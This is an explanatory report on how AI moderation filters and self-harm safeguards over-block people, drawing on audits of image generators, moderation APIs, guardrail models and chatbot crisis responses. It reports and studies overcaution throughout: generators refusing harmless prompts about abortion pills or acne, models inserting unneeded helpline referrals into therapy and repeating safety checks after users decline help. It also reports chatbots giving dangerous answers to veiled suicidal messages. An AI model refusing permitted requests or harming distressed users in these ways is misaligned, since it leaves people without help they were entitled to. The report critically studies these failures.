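In early 2023 the image generator Midjourney rejected any prompt containing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "sperm", "uterine", "urethra", "cervix", "hymen" or "vulva". It sometimes also temporarily locked out users who tried these words, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which summarised an investigation by MIT Technology Review. In April a reporter asked two generators for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Midjourney replied "The word 'abortion' is banned", and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 replied that the request might not follow its content policy. The Intercept's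 *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion*, which describes this test, also lists "condom", "IUD" and "speculum" among the words that Midjourney rejected, although "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" worked.

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, called the bans a temporary measure against sexual and violent images while the company improved its AI. The problem was real, since some of the gynaecological pictures that Midjourney did produce showed nudity and injuries unrelated to medicine. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies block prompts because it is cheaper and quicker than fixing the training data. He said this produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

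Midjourney over-filtered when it blocked the abortion pills, because the company's rules banned nudity and gore and the requested picture contained neither. DALL·E 2's refusal is harder to judge. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) lists "public and personal health" among the subjects restricted by OpenAI's image rules, so the refusal may have followed the policy as written.

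It is unclear whether Midjourney still blocks "abortion". In 2023, Holz said he was testing algorithms that would not rely on banned words. The company's guidelines page listed the banned words at the time. In June 2026, Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* said that it blocks some text and images automatically, but they no longer listed any words. Some blocks on reproductive subjects outlasted 2023, since Midjourney rejected prompts about menstruation and giving birth when Riccio and colleagues tested it for their 2024 paper.

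The current guidelines count "severed limbs" as gore, and a filter could mistake a healed amputation for a severed limb. They also tell users to avoid pictures of people in showers or on toilets, which would forbid a drawing that shows how to move from a wheelchair to a shower seat.

Riccio and colleagues gave 161 prompts to five image generators: Midjourney, DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and three from Stability AI. Most prompts asked for a realistic portrait of someone society might stigmatise. The generators blocked or restricted 24.17% of the 805 attempts.

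| Person in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Anorexic person | Four of the five rejected the prompt; Midjourney did not |
| Person with syphilis | Four of the five blocked it |
| Person with severe acne | Two drew the picture, then withheld it as unsafe |
| Obese person | Two drew the picture, then withheld it as unsafe |
| Person with mental health issues | At least one blocked or restricted it |
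| Mafia boss | All five allowed it |

A developer might reasonably fear that people would use pictures of anorexia to encourage it, but there is no obvious similar reason to withhold a portrait of somebody with acne. The researchers also found signs that the generators reacted to single words. All five rejected every prompt containing "nude", including one for a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture.

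The researchers ran each prompt only once per generator and present the results as illustrative. All six of their health prompts caused problems in at least one generator, but these covered anorexia and diseases such as leprosy and psoriasis. None of the 161 prompts mentioned a wheelchair user or a deaf or blind person. *OVERT* (2025), a much larger test with 4,600 harmless prompts, found that many image generators refuse such prompts. It sorts the prompts into nine safety categories, not by social group.

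### How a filter reaches a decision

A moderation API usually has a separate threshold for each category of harm. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) estimated OpenAI's thresholds by sending its API a large number of texts and seeing which scores came back with a flag. The threshold was about 0.71 for graphic violence, 0.58 for other violence, 0.40 for self-harm and 0.12 for instructions on self-harm.

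Because the thresholds differ, the highest score does not always decide the outcome. Suppose the API gives these invented scores to a summary of a film about a soldier with depression:

| Category | Score | Threshold | Score ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Self-harm | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Hate | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Violence has the highest score, but self-harm is the only category above its threshold, so OpenAI's API flags the summary for self-harm. The API flags a text if even one category exceeds its threshold. It had eleven categories at the time, and any of them could wrongly flag a harmless text.

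Some of the categories in Google's service are subjects rather than harms, including health, religion, politics and finance. Each score is the service's confidence that a text belongs to the category, so a high health score for an article about multiple sclerosis is correct. It causes over-filtering only if a developer chooses to block health content.

A guardrail model can work without scores. The developer gives a language model a written policy and a text, and asks whether the text violates the policy. Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories it violates. Proebsting and colleagues gave Llama Guard a policy with six categories. The policy forbade demeaning people because of a disability but allowed discussion of hate. It also allowed general information about self-harm, such as statistics.

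Anthropic published a much shorter example for developers who want to use Claude as a filter. It tells Claude to block content that promotes violence, illegal activity or hate speech, along with explicit sexual content and harmful misinformation or conspiracy theories, and to allow most other things. Claude must answer only "ALLOW" or "BLOCK". This method has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who finds the filter too strict has to rewrite the policy.

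### The speech suppression audit

Proebsting and colleagues tested five such services: Perspective, Google's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation API, Llama Guard and Claude with Anthropic's example policy. Their results, published in November 2025, are for versions from about 2024.

The researchers used seven datasets. Four were traditional collections of short texts, mostly online comments and tweets, with 543,859 items in all. One of these was the set of template sentences that Dixon and colleagues had built to test Jigsaw's classifier. The other three contained 23,722 longer texts, closer to what people ask generative AI to write: OpenAI's moderation test set, film plots and summaries of television episodes. For films and television, the researchers used age ratings to decide what was acceptable. A plot was acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, so flagging it counted as a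 mistake.

The researchers then marked which texts were about each of nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people. They identified films about disability by their Wikipedia categories, such as films about deaf people, and some other texts by words such as "wheelchair", "autism" and "depression".

They compared the word lists' results with human labels for 445,293 comments and report 98% accuracy for disability. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because only 5,522 of the comments concerned disability. A method that never found any would have been 98.8% accurate. The main results for these comments use the human labels, so this problem doesn't affect them.

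For a service that returns flags, the speech suppression ratio is:

ratio = false positive rate for the group / false positive rate for the whole dataset

Claude wrongly flagged 24.7% of the acceptable longer texts about men, almost three times the rate for all acceptable longer texts (about 8.3%).

For a service that returns only scores, the researchers took each acceptable text's highest category score, then divided the group's median by the median for all acceptable texts. A ratio of 2 means that the group's typical score is twice the overall one, but if those scores are 0.10 and 0.05, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would not block a text with either score.

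### What the audit found on disability

Proebsting and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of mentioning a group after allowing for the length of the text, the type of dataset and the other groups mentioned. A positive coefficient means more wrongful flags or higher scores. The results for disability were:

| Service | Regression coefficient | Ratio, short texts | Ratio, longer texts | Ratio, template sentences only |
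|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | +0.1590 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Jigsaw's Perspective (scores) | +0.0793 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 2.92 |
| Anthropic's Claude (flags) | +0.0545 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI (scores) | −0.0416 | 0.21 | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| OpenAI (flags) | −0.1525 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | −0.1798 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

In the regressions, three services treated acceptable text about disability worse than other text, and two treated it better. The effects on flags were small. A mention of disability raised the odds of a wrongful flag by about 6% with Claude, and lowered them by about 14% with OpenAI and 16% with Llama Guard. By comparison, a mention of a non-Christian religion nearly quadrupled the odds with Claude.

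Google has the largest positive coefficient, but this may not reflect a mistake. The researchers used the highest score in any category, including health, and found that Google's service tended to classify the longer texts about disability as health. Google's coefficient for Christian text was even larger, at +0.3053, presumably because the service correctly recognised the text as religious.

OpenAI's negative coefficient is also misleading. About 96% of the texts in the audit were short, so the regression mostly reflects how OpenAI handled short texts. On the longer texts, OpenAI wrongly flagged disability content at 2.88 times the overall rate (margin of error 2.02 to 3.77). The overall rate was about 3%, so roughly 9% of the acceptable longer texts about disability were wrongly flagged. That figure is more relevant than the regression to somebody using AI to write a story with a disabled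 character.

Even on short texts, OpenAI's result is partly due to the template sentences, which made up 4,542 of the 10,165 short texts about disability. OpenAI had trained its moderation model on similarly constructed sentences, and the model wrongly flagged almost none of the templates. It probably performs closer to average on real comments about disability.

But the ratio of 2.88 doesn't prove that disability itself triggered the flags. All nine groups had ratios above 1 for OpenAI's flags on the longer texts, which is possible because many texts mentioned none of the groups. The ratios for women and non-white people were both 2.95. Length may partly explain the ratio for disability, since nearly two thirds of the longer texts about disability were film plots, and every service except Llama Guard made more mistakes as texts got longer.

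The template sentences come closest to isolating the effect of a word. Their ratios for disability ranged from 0.0 for OpenAI's flags to 2.92 for Perspective's median scores, which don't measure how many sentences a filter would block. OpenAI's typical score for these sentences was also high, at 1.8 times the usual one, but hardly any crossed a threshold.

The services that report categories also flagged disability content for self-harm more often than other content. Proebsting and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes and associations between words. But their disability group includes films about mental disorders, and some of those plots probably involve suicide, so the filters could be reacting to the suicide and not the disability. Those flags may still be mistakes. The group also includes both blind people and people with bipolar disorder, so the audit can't show whether stories about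 blind people get these flags too.

### Why men and white people sometimes fared worst

For every service, at least one other group was worse affected than disabled people, on both the short and the longer texts. On the longer texts, text about men had the highest ratios with OpenAI's flags (5.05) and Claude (2.96). On the short ones, text about white people had the highest ratios with Llama Guard (2.33) and Claude (1.97). In the largest dataset, Claude flagged 12,407 of the 19,574 acceptable comments about white people, or 63%. Text about non-Christian religions was the most consistently affected, with a positive coefficient for every service.

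The subject of the texts probably explains much of this. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged short texts from each service and found that 42 of OpenAI's and 35 of Claude's concerned politics. Many were arguments about race or religion. Among the longer texts, violence was the most common theme for every service except Llama Guard. The plots about men may have contained more violence.

Some of the flags may also have been correct under the service's own policy. Anthropic's example told Claude to block conspiracy theories, but the people who labelled the comments were looking for toxic or hateful language. If Claude followed its instructions and blocked a politely worded conspiracy theory, the audit would count that as a false positive. The ratios therefore measure disagreement with the datasets' labels, and only part of that disagreement is over-filtering in the sense used here.

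Other flags are hard to justify under any policy. One of the acceptable texts that Perspective scored highest was a summary in which the cartoon character Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents. The researchers sampled 50 longer texts from Llama Guard's mistakes, and 34 of them contained no politics, religion, identity bias, sex, hate or violence.

### Training filters and guardrails on the same sentences

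In June 2026 Stranisci and colleagues published an audit of four filters for training data and three guardrail models, which they ran on sentences from Common Crawl. Some of the software was newer than what Proebsting and colleagues had tested. The guardrail models were Llama Guard 3, which has fourteen categories of harm; MD-Judge, which comes from academic researchers; and Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training filters included Shutterstock's word list and Dolma's toxicity classifier.

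| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT, a classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

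The figures show what share of the sentences mentioning each group the system flagged. All three guardrail models flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often, because it contains no slurs against transgender people.

These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary sentences, because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged. Among 257,210 sentences from the same web pages that no filter had flagged, each guardrail model marked between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. Llama Guard would therefore flag far fewer than 38.1% of all sentences that mention transgender people.

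Choosing the sentences this way also weakens the comparison between groups. Shutterstock's list is mainly sexual words, and it had flagged 76.8% of the transgender mentions in the set but 48.5% of the cisgender ones. More of the transgender mentions therefore contained such words, and guardrail models also screen for sexual content. The gap may come from pornography and escort adverts that mention transgender people, from the models flagging the word "transgender" itself, or from both. A fairer test would compare the groups across all sentences, or swap the group within a sentence, as Hutchinson and colleagues did with disability.

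The regional results need even more caution. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central America and 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europe. Shutterstock's list had flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences. That rate would be consistent with a batch of similar adverts from a few websites, but the audit does not describe the sentences. A region needed only 50 sentences to be included.

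Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged and 88.5% of what the training filters flagged, including a comment praising a film's lesbian and drag queen characters. But they also wanted to keep an advert for call girls in Hyderabad, partly so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. Many developers would agree with the flag on that advert.

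The 91.3% is not a general false positive rate for guardrail models, because the researchers oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, where at least one system had to be wrong. They also asked the students about removing text from a collection, not about whether a chatbot should accept a prompt or show an answer. The guardrail models received each sentence alone, as if a user had typed it, without the context that might have shown it to be harmless.

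The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences. Both usually chose to keep a sentence, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. That is moderate agreement, and a larger and more varied group might have judged differently. The audit covers only gender and region, not disability.

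### How errors build up across filters

A request to an image generator may have to pass a prompt check and then an output check. If each wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable requests, independently of the other, 90% pass the first check and 90% of those pass the second. That leaves 81%, so the two checks together block 19%. With more filters, where p₁, p₂ and so on are their false positive rates, the total is:

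share wrongly blocked = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

But filters often make the same mistakes. If both checks wrongly block exactly the same requests, the total stays at 10%. For any two filters, the total is the sum of their rates minus the share of requests that both would wrongly block.

Stranisci and colleagues' audit suggests that real filters fall between these cases. Kappa was about 0.25 between Shutterstock's list and Llama Guard, and about 0.50 between the list and each of the other two guardrail models. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed more with a word list from 2012 than with Llama Guard. If two filters' mistakes overlapped to the same degree as their decisions in general, the totals would be:

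| Overlap between two filters that each wrongly block 10% | Total wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| They fail on exactly the same items | 10% |
| Kappa of 0.50 | 14.5% |
| Kappa of 0.25 | 16.75% |
| Independent | 19% |

The last figure isn't quite the maximum, since two filters that never failed on the same item would block 20%. The middle rows are only a guide, because the audit measured agreement on all decisions, right and wrong. The calculation also doesn't apply directly to a training filter followed by a guardrail model, because the training filter removes one person's web page and the guardrail model blocks another person's request months later. Their effects can still combine, because a model that has learned little about a subject may give poor answers to the requests that get through.

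Repeated checks can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose each of three independent checks wrongly blocks 6% of requests that mention a disability and 2% of other requests. Together they wrongly block about 16.9% and 5.9%. The first rate is still about three times the second, but the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 11.

Overlap also affects how easily a developer can correct the errors. When two independent filters each wrongly block 10%, fixing one cuts the total from 19% to 10%. When both wrongly block the same items, fixing one changes nothing, because the other still blocks them. Adobe could solve the wheelchair user's problem by taking "handicapped" off its list, but only if no other filter in Firefly blocked the word.

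## Self-harm safeguards and people with mental health conditions

Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die still needs help after a filter blocks the message. Developers have therefore built safeguards that can change the chatbot's answer, show a helpline number or alert another person. These safeguards can also react to people who mention mental illness but are in no danger.

### What a chatbot does with a worrying message

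Training shapes a chatbot's first response to a user who may be in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides to good and bad replies, which the company checked with outside experts and uses to train its models. The models learn to respond to direct and indirect signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and to suggest professional help. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes similar training for Claude, as well as instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai.

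On Claude.ai, a separate classifier scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. ChatGPT may instead switch models partway through a conversation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company believes these models apply its safety rules more consistently.

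ChatGPT refuses requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm and shows local crisis services. The companies say much less about eating disorders, although OpenAI's stricter limits for users under 18 cover them.

The strongest measure is to alert someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how an adult can nominate a friend, relative or carer, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive similar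 alerts.

### Deaths, lawsuits and a Californian law

Before Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide, she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, NPR reports in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Families of other people who died have sued OpenAI. Some claim that ChatGPT encouraged their relative to die or helped with the planning, according to *OpenAI introduces new ‘Trusted Contact’ safeguard for cases of possible self-harm*, a news report from May 2026.

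Researchers have also recorded dangerous replies. In one test, a message to OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned a lost job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, and the model listed some. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, cite this as an example of a chatbot failing to recognise a thinly veiled message. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The company was adjusting its thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should, and trying to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

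OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is 1.2 million people. Clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in 630 cases about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those cases because models tend to fail on them, so the result doesn't show how either model handles a typical conversation.

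Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, note that since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Operators must also report on how they use their crisis procedures. *Beyond the Single Turn* warns that such laws may encourage standard replies that protect the company legally but ignore the user's circumstances. It would be easy to prove in court that a company failed to make a referral, but a company would rarely get into trouble for making an unnecessary one.

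### Mistaking a subject for a crisis

The message "I was suicidal in 2019, but my medication has kept me well since" shares most of its vocabulary with a message from someone in danger. So do a request from a person whose flatmate has talked about dying and a novelist's draft about a grieving father. A reply that begins by asking these users whether they are safe misreads them, although a helpline number might be useful to the flatmate.

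Anthropic designed its classifier to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so a banner on a novelist's draft is not over-filtering. Anthropic presumably reasoned that some people describe their own feelings through a character, and that a novelist can ignore a banner.

Crisis messages do more harm in therapy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models on exercises from prolonged exposure, a treatment in which patients revisit a traumatic memory to learn that they can bear the distress. It found 274 cases in which models inserted references to helplines or emergency services when this was clinically inappropriate. Google's Gemini produced 139, Alibaba's Qwen 83, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 50 and Anthropic's Sonnet only 2. One of the paper's judges warned that these messages could undermine the patient's trust in the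 treatment. Sonnet's low count suggests that developers can avoid many of them without removing crisis support.

*Beyond the Single Turn* collected other examples from users. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though several hadn't when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt the chatbot was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared. A disabled woman objected to replies telling her to take a walk outside, which she found ableist and sometimes distressing.

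Harm-reduction advice, which aims to make a risky activity less dangerous, is harder to judge. The researchers showed mental health professionals a case in which a chatbot had refused to tell a user where to find methamphetamine. One professional understood the refusal but said that a clinician would ask what the person needed. She imagined a tenant whose landlord would accept the drug instead of rent. A chatbot could refuse to say where to find the drug and still ask what the user needs.

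Refusals of harmless requests may be rare in some leading models. Anthropic tested Claude with single messages on subjects such as suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, refused 0.075% of them, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. This test counted refusals, so it would probably miss an unnecessary helpline number in an otherwise good answer. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. Anthropic penalised responses for too much caution as well as too little, and did not report which was more common.

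OpenAI's October 2025 report gives no comparable figure for harmless requests. Pairs of clinicians in the report agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, so some replies that one clinician calls a misfire will seem sensible to another.

### Why most alerts about a rare danger are mistaken

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Take an illustrative million conversations, of which 0.15% show real danger. This borrows OpenAI's estimate, although OpenAI was counting weekly users and not conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

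| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No real danger | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the alerts (1,350 of 11,335) are correct. The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.135% for half the alerts to be correct. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote to its report: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

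The mistaken alerts will fall more often on people who are well but talk openly about their illness, because they mention many of the same things as people in danger, such as diagnoses, medication, hospital stays and earlier suicide attempts. Moderation services similarly flag text about disability for self-harm.

Some more invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 50,000 of the safe conversations openly discuss mental illness, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of them:

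| Safe conversations | Number | Share wrongly flagged | Mistaken alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly discuss mental illness | 50,000 | 15% | 7,500 |
| All others | 948,500 | 0.26% | 2,485 |
| Total | 998,500 | 1% | 9,985 |

People who discuss mental illness now account for about 5% of the safe conversations but 75% of the mistaken alerts. This gives them a speech suppression ratio of 15, even though the detector's overall false positive rate is still 1%.

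The risk of error would also add up for these people over repeated conversations. If mistakes were independent, someone who had ten such conversations would have about an 80% chance of at least one mistaken alert, compared with under 3% for ten conversations about other things. OpenAI could replace these invented figures with real ones by having clinicians review a sample of flagged conversations and record how many came from people describing a past or stable illness.

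### What a mistaken alert costs

In the example, the detector wrongly flags about 7.4 people for each person it correctly flags. A response is therefore worth making only if it helps a person in danger more than 7.4 times as much as it harms a person wrongly flagged. Some responses to an alert may meet this condition while others don't.

If a helpline banner helps even a few people to call for support, that probably outweighs the brief irritation to everyone else, provided that the chatbot still answers their question. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* includes an entry for readers who are not in a crisis.

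A refusal does more harm to people with mental health conditions because they lose the answer and may also feel blamed. Some people in *Beyond the Single Turn* described refusals as shaming, and one professional thought a depressed person would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. People who are ill but safe are therefore more likely both to be refused by mistake and to take it badly.

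Mistakenly alerting another person can do even more harm, because the message could reveal a condition that the user had kept private or frighten a relative for no reason. OpenAI admits that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. Human review should reduce these mistakes, though OpenAI has not given the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers passed on 90% of the correct alerts in the example and 10% of the mistaken ones, they would send 1,215 correct alerts and about 999 mistaken ones, so just over half would be correct. But strangers would have reviewed nearly 10,000 conversations with people who were in no danger.

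Adults choose whether to use Trusted Contact, which makes the feature easier to justify but means it protects only those who planned ahead. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up.

A police visit can do the most damage. Neither Trusted Contact nor the Claude banner calls the police, but a helpline might, so suggesting one can carry a risk. Operators of 988, the American suicide and crisis line, may trace a caller or send police if they believe the person is in imminent danger. *Beyond the Single Turn* cites news reports of such encounters ending badly, particularly for marginalised people. One woman in the study said that 988 had checked her location and that she now found the line of very limited use.

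### What people do after a chatbot turns them away

Many professionals nonetheless would rather a chatbot be too cautious than not cautious enough. The ten interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* generally supported referring users to human care. One reasoned that nobody can predict how a distressed person will interpret a chatbot's words, so the best it can do is defer to professionals. Some users came to agree, including a man who was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it was right. He noted that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

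The study also surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals, who rated the effects of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07, close to the midpoint, and users' ratings averaged 3.64. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49). These ratings are opinions about example cases, which the researchers took mostly from online complaints. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves.

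People who can't get help from a chatbot may not get it from a person, although those who argue for caution assume they will. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, and none reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One respondent went to sleep instead, and complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". More than half had never tried a helpline, and a third had turned to AI because they feared other people would judge them.

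But 60% took a useful step after talking to the chatbot. They used a coping technique it had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%). This suggests a conversation can lead people towards human help, although they might have sought it anyway. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, so the sample probably over-represents people who had good experiences. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts.

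Evidence from outside AI also casts doubt on whether referrals alone are enough. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw helpline details while searching online about suicide called the helpline. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, so those who most need a referral may be the most likely to decline it.

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with a statement of suicidal thoughts. In 99.7% of the conversations, the first reply suggested outside help. Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* on research that found chatbots often failed to refer users to help. Nepal and colleagues may have found so few failures because their scripts stated suicidal thoughts openly.

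The scripted user then declined help up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept suggesting it, and finally changed the subject to medieval history. Chatbots varied enormously:

| Chatbot | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies asking about safety while the user declined help | Replies asking about safety after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
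| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 38.2% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 22.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its advice to seek outside help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, but asked about safety in every reply until the subject changed. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could discourage someone from turning to other people. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them from doing so, so a person who feared a police visit would usually not have been prompted to mention it.

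All the scripted users were suicidal, so the test can't show how often chatbots needlessly check on people who are well. But the table suggests that if GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly flagged a user as suicidal, nine out of ten replies might still include a question about their safety, even after the user had moved on to asking what medieval people ate. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that consumer apps may add.

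Refusing to engage is not reliably safer, even when the danger is real. In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts, most of them from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts or a collection about self-harm. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21–28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B refused or deflected 9–19%. Most of the other models rarely refused. They also checked every reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. Depending on the model, 18–64% of replies to the Reddit posts had at least one fault.

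Giving the models labels for the themes of suicidal thinking in a post made them refuse less, but half of them then gave more faulty replies. Llama's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. The models did much better with a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, checking immediate safety and suggesting support. When they received both the protocol and the labels, only 1.9–3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault, and the models that had refused most also refused less. Another language model scored the replies, so the results are evidence of better replies but not of better outcomes. They still suggest that developers don't have to choose between refusing and replying dangerously.

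Chatbots can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing to answer. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of risk. Judd warns that this may feel like abandonment and discourage people from seeking help elsewhere.

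Little is known about what people do after a chatbot refuses to answer them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, one user went to a different chatbot, and another accepted that the refusal was meant for safety but "still felt like nobody could help me". None of these studies followed people over time or compared people who were refused with similar people who received a careful answer. They also don't show how many people with a stable illness stop mentioning it after an unwanted crisis message. Ajmani and colleagues could survey only people who had survived their crisis, so their sample leaves out anyone who died after a chatbot's reply or refusal.

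## Ableist abuse that filters miss, and the choice of threshold

Filters also fail disabled people by letting abuse through. Many disabled people find it insulting when someone tells an autistic person that autism is a gift that makes them smart, but a filter may pass this comment because it contains only pleasant words. The same filter may block an autistic person who calls himself an "aspie", a word from Asperger's syndrome that some autistic people use for themselves and others dislike. Both mistakes happen when a filter reacts to the words without accounting for who is speaking and why.

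### Reading words without their context

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) had four small open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek label 2,121 sentences as ableist or not ableist towards autistic people. The models often marked "aspie" and "autie" as ableist even when the writers were clearly describing themselves. They also marked nearly every sentence containing a slur, including ones that quoted someone else to disagree with them. But they did not flag sentences calling autism a "deficit" or an "illness", even after the researchers had given them 58 examples of such language that people had labelled anti-autistic.

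Allowing those sentences isn't always a mistake, because doctors routinely describe autism in terms of deficits and many content policies would permit such descriptions. The errors on "aspie" are harder to excuse. These models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the study is better evidence of how the errors arise than of how common they are now.

Small changes in the instructions can also greatly affect a model's results. *AUTALIC* (2024), which introduced the sentences that Rizvi and colleagues used, reports that Llama's F1 score was 67% higher when it was asked whether a sentence was "anti-autistic" than when it was asked whether the sentence was "ableist toward people with autism". The F1 score combines how much abuse a model catches with how many of its flags are right. A developer writing a policy for a guardrail model could easily choose the worse wording without knowing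 it.

Commercial services also make both kinds of error. The moderation APIs that Hartmann and colleagues audited reacted to words such as "disabled" even in harmless text, and Google's service wrongly flagged up to 99% of harmless statements about Jewish and disabled people in the machine-written ToxiGen collection. Words such as "lucky", "strong" and "brave" helped hateful text pass, which is a particular problem for disability because ableist remarks are often phrased as compliments ("you're so brave").

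These services probably miss hatred of disabled people for other reasons besides a lack of context. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of it. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* attributes classifiers' poor recognition of ableist language to a lack of research on it.

### Twitch's disability filter

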